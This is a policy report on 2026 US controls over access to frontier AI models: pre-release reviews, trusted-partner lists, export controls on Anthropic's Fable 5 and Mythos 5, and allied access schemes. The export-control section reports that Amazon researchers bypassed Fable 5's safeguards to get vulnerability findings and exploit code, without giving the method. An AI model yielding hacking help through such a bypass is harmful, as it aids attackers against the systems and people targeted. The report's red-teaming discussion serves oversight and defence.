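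By 13 October the White House still hadn't published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the main unknowns: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### How a company gets onto the list

Anthropic publishes the evidence requirements for security firms that want to join its programme. The White House has published no equivalent for its list of trusted partners, so companies have to infer the criteria from the order and from reports of which companies have been admitted.

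The order's emphasis on critical infrastructure suggests that companies running power grids, banks or hospitals have a good case for becoming trusted partners. It also directs CISA to help smaller operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools and, "where appropriate", covered frontier models. These are among the organisations that *Asymmetry by Design* warned could miss out. But the order doesn't reserve places for them, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear where the money for this help would come from.

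Companies had to go through OpenAI to get access to GPT-5.6, so one with no relationship with OpenAI would probably have struggled to be considered, however important its systems were. De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had been approved by early August and called the list of them potentially the most consequential part of the process.

In July, CNBC cited two people who said that the Trump administration would now decide which companies could use the latest AI models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) summarised the claim as a requirement for explicit approval of the partner lists for Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. One of CNBC's sources said that the administration would do this through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software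 vulnerabilities that the White House had launched that week.

A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That doesn't fully answer the report, because the government could leave the release of a model to its developer and still control who gets it early. If CNBC's source is right about Gold Eagle, the programme also goes beyond the order, which asks the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes but gives it no role in choosing users.

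Completing the framework in August didn't clear this up. In September, The Information described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" but reported widespread confusion about the programme.

Developers' later schemes suggest a smaller, or at least less visible, role for the government. Of the three tiers Anthropic opened in October, only Specialized Access involves a joint review with the government. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers from its own Daybreak Red tier, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reported that the rest of the tier would follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber more dangerous than GPT-5.6, so the government would presumably be at least as interested in who uses it. Officials may have checked the names privately, or they may have become more willing to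 rely on OpenAI's vetting.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest case that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner, who also wrote the October list of open questions, argues that the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. He says no single step creates a licence, but together the steps have the same effect. The threat behind them is the June export-control directive, which showed other developers what could happen if they resisted.

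The order's promise not to require licences covers only its section on frontier models, and the Commerce Department used a separate power for the directive. Conner therefore overstates the conflict when he calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of that promise. His practical point is stronger, because the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market only two weeks before the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI objected but still waited for approval, which makes it hard to believe that the company felt free to refuse.

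There has been less evidence of compulsion since then. Google said in July that it had shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but a company might do this willingly, to get free testing or to stay on good terms with a large customer. Ropes & Gray had predicted gentler pressure when Trump signed the order. Once most companies join a voluntary scheme, joining tends to become expected, and companies that stay out risk their reputations.

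"De facto licensing" therefore describes the GPT-5.6 release well, but it fits the later releases less clearly. The phrase also implies protections that the review lacks. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, get a written reason if it is refused, and appeal. De Mooy wants developers to have the same protections in the pre-release review.

Conner accepts that the government sometimes needs to stop a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly objects to the lack of limits. For example, the administration could secretly give early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Both cases are hypothetical, but nothing in the order would prevent the first or require anyone to disclose it. Conner wants Congress to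 create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI has three worries about access decisions that governments and companies make in private: fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

Fragmentation means that each company and government sets its own terms, with no shared definition of "access". RUSI points out that "trusted partner" is a political designation that doesn't specify a level of access. Indeed, the order doesn't state whether partners get a version with fewer safeguards, what they may do with it, or how long they keep it. Anthropic's tiers specify most of these terms. RUSI also contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to request information and evaluate models. A common framework might help the companies invited to the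 August meeting, but everyone else still has to guess what access includes.

RUSI's concern about exclusion applies mainly to countries outside the United States. The order doesn't limit partners to Americans, but Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. In October, Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped its request to keep unreleased models from British testers (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

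RUSI uses "capture" to mean that the government could shape what an AI company sells, which is roughly the reverse of the usual complaint that companies control their regulators. A developer that negotiates alone has little leverage, especially if the government has already penalised it, and it may also want to stay close to the government as a valuable customer. The GPT-5.6 talks fit this description, as OpenAI made changes to satisfy officials under no published standard. Some of those changes may have made the model safer, but without a standard, customers can't tell which ones dealt with a real danger and which only pleased officials.

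RUSI also asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the number everyone could accept. After industry lobbying, the period was cut from 90 days to 30, which suggests that bargaining played a large part.

### The case for a secret and voluntary review

In the order, the administration justifies keeping the review voluntary by crediting American leadership in AI to the refusal to burden companies with regulation. Sacks argued more specifically that a short review of exceptional models wouldn't delay releases. His prediction was only partly right. GPT-5.6 was arguably exceptional enough to qualify for review, if it did match Mythos, but its general release still came about two weeks late.

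The White House has said much less in defence of secrecy, and Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, makes a better argument for it than the administration has made in public. The column argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyberattack and defence capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The choice of the NSA to run the benchmark fits this argument. The argument also implies that customers shouldn't take much comfort from a model having been through the review.

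If the test questions were public, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which methods of attack worry the NSA most. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts these reasons for secrecy but argues that they don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. As a precedent, De Mooy cites US export rules, under which the government has for decades published the strength of encryption that triggers controls while keeping its assessment methods classified.

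Security might justify hiding partners' names, because hackers could target organisations known to have a powerful model. It is a weaker reason for hiding how companies become partners, because the criteria would reveal very little. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so officials chose to keep the rest of the framework private. Officials have also reduced what the public learns from existing tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its reports.

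In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right was asking for the framework to be published. According to CNA, the White House's 3 December statement on a separate voluntary AI accord gave dates by which six companies would hire external auditors and have board committees review their compliance. The White House could publish the criteria for trusted partners in the same way.

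## How export controls cut off access and exemptions restore it

The pre-release review is formally voluntary, but the Commerce Department has compulsory powers over exports. It used them against Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed the order, requiring the company to get a government licence before letting foreigners use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026.

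### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved the release. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

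Technically, this was a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for permission. But applying was no use, because hundreds of millions of people were using Fable 5 and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it didn't comply. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours and left its older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running. Because the letter covered every destination, moving the model to a data centre in Frankfurt would also have needed a licence.

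Lutnick seems to have expected a complete shutdown. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's account, reproduced in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that Friday that the company now couldn't make the model available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

Americans inside the United States could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up with an email address and a form that doesn't ask for nationality. A company can estimate a user's location from their IP address, but commercial software can easily disguise that address. Location also wouldn't identify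 foreigners already in the United States.

Even asking people their nationality would have misclassified some of them. Anthropic and most of the press wrote about "foreign nationals", but the letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. An Indian engineer with a green card could therefore use the models, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

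A system that applied the letter accurately would have to establish at least four things:

- who the user is, from an identity document matched to the person;
- whether the user is a US citizen or permanent resident, which many identity documents don't show;
- where the user is, since the letter also covered transfers abroad;
- whether the person who passed these checks is the one now using the account.

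Business customers make this much harder. Greenberg Traurig warned companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the controls could apply to models built into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. Anthropic can see which customer's software sent an API request, but not which employee typed the question. The customer would have to check its own staff, contractors and affiliates, and find every tool that passed their work to Fable 5. R Street adds that the directive did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

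R Street calls compliance "completely impossible". That is fair for compliance at short notice on a Friday evening, but too strong as a general claim. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic soon changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data. Since October, the company has also checked government ID for individuals who want its lowest tier of cyber access. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have kept a service running for verified Americans, though a much smaller one than Fable 5.

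### The reported reasons

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* noted that his letter didn't mention cybersecurity. Anthropic learned about the cybersecurity concern verbally.

The concern came from Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor and one of its computing suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after the company refused.

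Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. When it later ran the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, Chinese military intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

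This reply works much better for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that about 100 security experts disputed that description in an open letter. They called Mythos-class models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift the controls.

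With Mythos, officials worried instead about who Anthropic had given access to. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post account in which the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told it that about 50 more had access. Anthropic took several days to name them, and in that time officials began to consider export controls. They later found on the list a South Korean telecom company they suspected of links to China. WIRED identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier.

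The evidence of a link looks weak. Tom's Hardware found that SK Telecom made about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, although its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests. SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group, got access to Mythos at the same time. SK Telecom denies any ties to China.

The Post and WIRED disagree about how much this mattered. The Post's sources say the company was central to the decision to block foreign access. WIRED reports that the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, that Anthropic did so immediately, and that nobody threatened export controls. It attributes the controls to the separate dispute over Amazon's findings. WIRED's account fits the letter better in one respect, because concern about a partner that had already been removed wouldn't explain taking Fable 5 away from the public. But the bypass doesn't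 explain why vetted partners lost Mythos 5, since they already had a version with fewer safeguards. Officials probably acted on both concerns, having already lost some trust in Anthropic over the Korean case.

Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the export controls. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber capabilities. This evidence is circumstantial, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss because Commerce did not publish its reasons.

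### How a letter can create a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, BIS publishes a list of controlled items for exporters to check. But it can also write to a single company to say that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and BIS doesn't publish them.

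BIS has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern particular buyers whom officials suspect of weapons work. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter. He explained that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Cutting off two models worldwide was therefore procedurally easier than approving a licence for one customer.

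Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps the same section requires. They also asked in their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

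The other ground is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities give that concern some factual basis. But it considers it unprecedented to use a rule about a few named countries to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

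Under the deemed-export rule, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It is hard to say whether an AI company "releases" anything when it answers a prompt.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says Commerce might be trying to control the model's weights, its outputs, or any access to the running model.

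The weights are the easiest case, since anyone who has them has the technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein thought such a control could backfire by locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a Biden-era rule that put weights on the control list.

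A more creative argument is that the models' outputs are exports. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might count. Anthropic certainly releases the models' answers to users. However, Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. The argument also can't easily justify blocking a foreigner who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless Anthropic's filters are so weak that only a total ban would stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

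Most of the legal dispute is over whether remote access counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the software or its source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

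Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from BIS's rules. BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, design or code.

Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on many of another model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, selling answers starts to look like releasing it. The essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. That seems a good answer to the legal point. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, so it would justify limits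 on heavy users more readily than a ban on every foreigner.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable defence of acting fast, but it assumes that access is an export. Rozenshtein also called the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but he wrote this the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

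The courts never settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The case was dismissed once foreign users had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Commerce can therefore make the same claim again without a ruling against it.

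### The exemption of 26 June

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and they met officials almost every day. The ban was still in force when the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allied countries in the middle of the month. Two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick sent a second, to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to:

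- organisations named in an attached list, Annex A;
- those organisations' foreign employees;
- Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The exemption avoided the nationality problem because Anthropic only had to confirm that a customer was on the list, and the customer didn't have to separate its American staff from the others. The letter apparently mentioned only employees, so a listed company that relied on foreign contractors would still have needed to check whether those contractors could use the model.

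Press reports differ on the list's length. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, including many Fortune 500 companies (*US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), while The Wall Street Journal reported "dozens". According to Chatham House, all the organizations on the list were American. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

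Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick also left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged, so for the next few days approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safer for the public. This makes some sense if officials trusted the approved users more than the safeguards.

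### Two firms, one list

Suppose two American companies each have 1,000 staff in the United States, 200 of them foreign nationals without permanent residence. Both had access to Mythos 5 as Glasswing partners before the ban. Assume for simplicity that Anthropic lets all their staff use it. The government puts only one of the companies on the list. The table shows how many people at each company could use each model and, in brackets, how many the export controls allowed to use it.

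| Date | Fable 5, listed firm | Fable 5, unlisted firm | Mythos 5, listed firm | Mythos 5, unlisted firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) |
| 13 June | 0 (800) | 0 (800) | 0 (800) | 0 (800) |
| 27 June | 0 (800) | 0 (800) | 1,000 (1,000), once reconnected | 0 (800) |
| 1 July | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) | 1,000 (1,000) | 0 (1,000) until Anthropic restores access |

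On 13 June, the letter didn't prohibit the 800 Americans and permanent residents at each company from using the model, but they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from the other 200 staff. On 27 June, the 200 foreign staff at the listed company could use Mythos 5, while the 800 Americans and permanent residents at the unlisted company still could not, even though they didn't need a licence under the wording of the first letter. Anthropic described the government's approval as covering a particular set of organisations, and it reopened the model only to them.

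Most companies had never been Glasswing partners, so they had no access to Mythos 5 on any of these dates and lost only Fable 5.

### The lifting of controls

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. DW lists the conditions from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters: Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

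Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it would interrupt harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, at first on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow.

Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic had restored it to the approved US organisations, but said it was still coordinating with the government about its other American and foreign Glasswing partners. By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give those partners access, but the government's informal approval still mattered.

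According to Anthropic, Commerce's AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it weakens the case for withdrawing Fable 5. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the testing centre's job. He also insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon, but he didn't produce an assessment from before 12 June.

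The difficulty arose partly because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a company or government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A government might reasonably want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

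Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical thresholds that concern it, using an existing category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know whether its models met them. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When he was asked what would make the next company cooperate with the voluntary review, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

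## Proposals to give allied countries their own access tier

The June ban applied to users in allied countries as much as to those in China. Three days after it began, G7 leaders met at Evian, France, and some of them looked for a way to exempt allies.

### What happened at Evian

Most of what is known comes from three diplomats who spoke to Reuters. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use American frontier models despite the ban. They spoke mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on 15 June. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* reports the reasoning that allies could use the models to build better cyber defences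 against rivals such as China.

It isn't clear who first proposed a tier for allied countries. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that several countries' representatives raised the idea with Lutnick, while CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says Lutnick pitched it to them. The first account fits better with what US officials were saying that week. A source close to Trump gave Britain's request for its own exemption "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report cited in Stan's *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (2026). An administration official called exempting a country "completely illogical", according to a New York Post report summarised in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). But Lutnick may have had something narrower in mind than exempting whole countries, such as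 a list of companies.

On 17 June, President Macron of France led further talks with the other leaders and technology executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he expected progress within weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. In their joint statement, the leaders asked officials to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Reuters' reports from the summit mention no agreed text, list of members or conditions on data.

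Macron got wider access, but not through a scheme for allies. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June also referred to "certain trusted partners". He meant the American organisations on his list. Four days later he lifted the controls altogether, removing the ban the G7 scheme was meant to get around. There is no public sign that the governments agreed on anything afterwards. On 2 July, Axios still described the administration as blocking allies from the most powerful models, and the Commerce Department can reimpose controls, so the allies' original problem remains.

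### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US government had already designed a system of country tiers, though mainly for chips. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025, a week before it left office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes its three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, which could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) names them as Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
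- Tier 2 was most of the world, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. Each country could import chips equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip at the time, through 2027. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and companies could apply for more.
- Tier 3 was countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. The government would refuse nearly all their applications.

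CSIS calculated that a Tier 2 country's allowance would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which would do the same amount of work as 50,000 H100s. The country therefore wouldn't lose anything in absolute terms. But Tier 1 countries could keep buying chips, so the gap would grow each year. CSIS says the aim was to keep Tier 2 at least a generation behind.

The Framework also limited where large companies could put their computing power. A company based in Tier 1 could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its advanced computing power in Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

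Suppose an American cloud company had 100,000 identical chips. At least 50,000 would have to be in the United States, and the other 50,000 could all be in places like Germany or Japan. It could put up to 25,000 of those in Tier 2 countries instead, but no more than 7,000 in any one country, so it would have to spread 25,000 over at least four countries. Most companies were already within these limits, but Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia and would probably have exceeded the 7% cap.

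The part closest to today's disputes was a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requirement for a licence to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, about ten times what the leading models of the time had used. Approved companies could send weights to Tier 1 countries without a licence, and open-weight models were exempt. The requirement governed where a developer could keep copies of its model, so it would have affected a customer who needed the model to run in Warsaw much more than one willing to send questions to a data centre in Virginia.

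The Framework was unpopular with the countries it put in Tier 2 and with the companies that wanted to sell to them. CSIS expected those countries to try to get into Tier 1, move closer to China, or work together on less advanced technologies that Washington couldn't control. It also thought the exemption for open-weight models would push those countries towards Chinese developers, which release the weights of many of their models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the Framework's message to 120 nations was that they couldn't count on American AI.

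The Trump administration withdrew the Framework in May 2025, the week it was due to take effect. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the European Commission was pleased, having objected that the Framework gave dozens of countries "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a replacement under which the US would share AI with "trusted foreign countries".

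### The November 2026 chip rule

The Commerce Department took a long time to replace the Framework. It withdrew one chip rule in March 2026 and released another on 16 November. The November rule formally removes the Framework's country tiers and its control on model weights, which had stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. But it doesn't create a new list of trusted countries.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule mainly targets Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. Exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than a set amount of computing power (roughly 760 H100s) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies after delivery, so a data centre in Frankfurt that already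 has the chips may need permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Unlike the Framework, which listed the most trusted countries, the new rule lists the ones officials worry about, so close allies get no special status beyond being left off the list.

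WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on BIS's legal power to do all of this. It cites BIS's earlier advice that such services aren't exports, and the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported but which hasn't become law. Critics raised much the same objections over Fable 5 in June. The new rule probably makes it only a little easier for BIS to claim control over remote use of a model, because the rule depends on chips that someone has physically exported, and a foreign customer of Anthropic may be using chips that never left the United States.

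### Promoting American AI abroad

One part of the Commerce Department restricts exports and another promotes them. President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to get other countries to build on American technology before they choose Chinese alternatives. Groups of companies offer complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which the government markets to foreign buyers.

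Unlike the White House's pre-release framework, the programme has published criteria, which Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists. Each consortium must name a target country or region and explain how its package would serve US interests there. The government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Foreign companies can join unless they are based in China or Chinese-owned. The Commerce Secretary makes the final decision after consulting other departments, and Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad* reports that the Commerce Department uses no set scoring system.

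The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, the same day it released the chip rule. According to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, the consortia get priority in export licensing, access to federal finance, and help reaching foreign governments. Applications for a second kind of consortium, formed for a particular deal, were due to open on 30 November.

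The meaning of the "national champions" label is less clear. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that the administration would soon give it to more than two dozen companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* lists the possible benefits as faster export licences, government support abroad and federal finance, citing the Commerce Department's website for the AI Exports Program. "National champions" may therefore just be another name for the companies in that program. However, IT之家 describes the champions list as a separate plan that was still to come. There is no clear evidence that the administration has formally given any company the title.

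In either case, the benefits go to sellers. A foreign government that buys one of these packages gets technology that Washington has vetted, but the published terms don't promise it early access to restricted models or protect it from another ban like the one in June. During that ban, Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out that the administration was offering exporters faster licences while stopping Anthropic from serving anyone abroad.

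IFP, a think tank that advised the Commerce Department on the programme, recommends cloud services run by American companies, partly because the operator can check customers and "revoke access if necessary". That is a sensible safeguard against smuggling, but it might make allies hesitate, and Macron said it would put buyers off. To reassure them, IFP suggests data centres in the buyer's country and confidential computing, a hardware technique that keeps data hidden while a machine processes it. Both measures help with privacy, but an American operator could still switch the service off.

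The programme may also have less influence than its publicity suggests. IFP estimates that the two main federal lenders have about $305 billion to spend on all kinds of projects over six years, while large American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

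The table shows how differently these schemes treat foreign users.

| Scheme | Who gets favourable treatment | What they get | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Framework | 18 allies, plus approved companies | Advanced chips, and weights in some cases | Unenforced since May 2025, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| G7 "trusted partners" idea | Countries or companies | Use of restricted American models | No agreement made public |
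| Lutnick's letter of 26 June | Listed American organisations and their foreign staff | Use of Mythos 5 without a licence | Overtaken when he lifted the controls on 30 June |
| AI Exports Program | Consortia led by industry | Marketing, finance and faster licensing | First 33 consortia named |
| November chip rule | American companies in five listed countries | Chips without the new country licence | Released on 16 November |

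### Trusting a country, a company or a person

If governments return to the Evian idea, they will have to decide what kind of partner to trust. A list of countries would be easiest for developers to apply. It would admit small hospitals and software firms unknown to officials in Washington, but also any Chinese-owned company with an office in Paris. The Framework dealt with such companies by using the location of their ultimate parent as well as where they operated.

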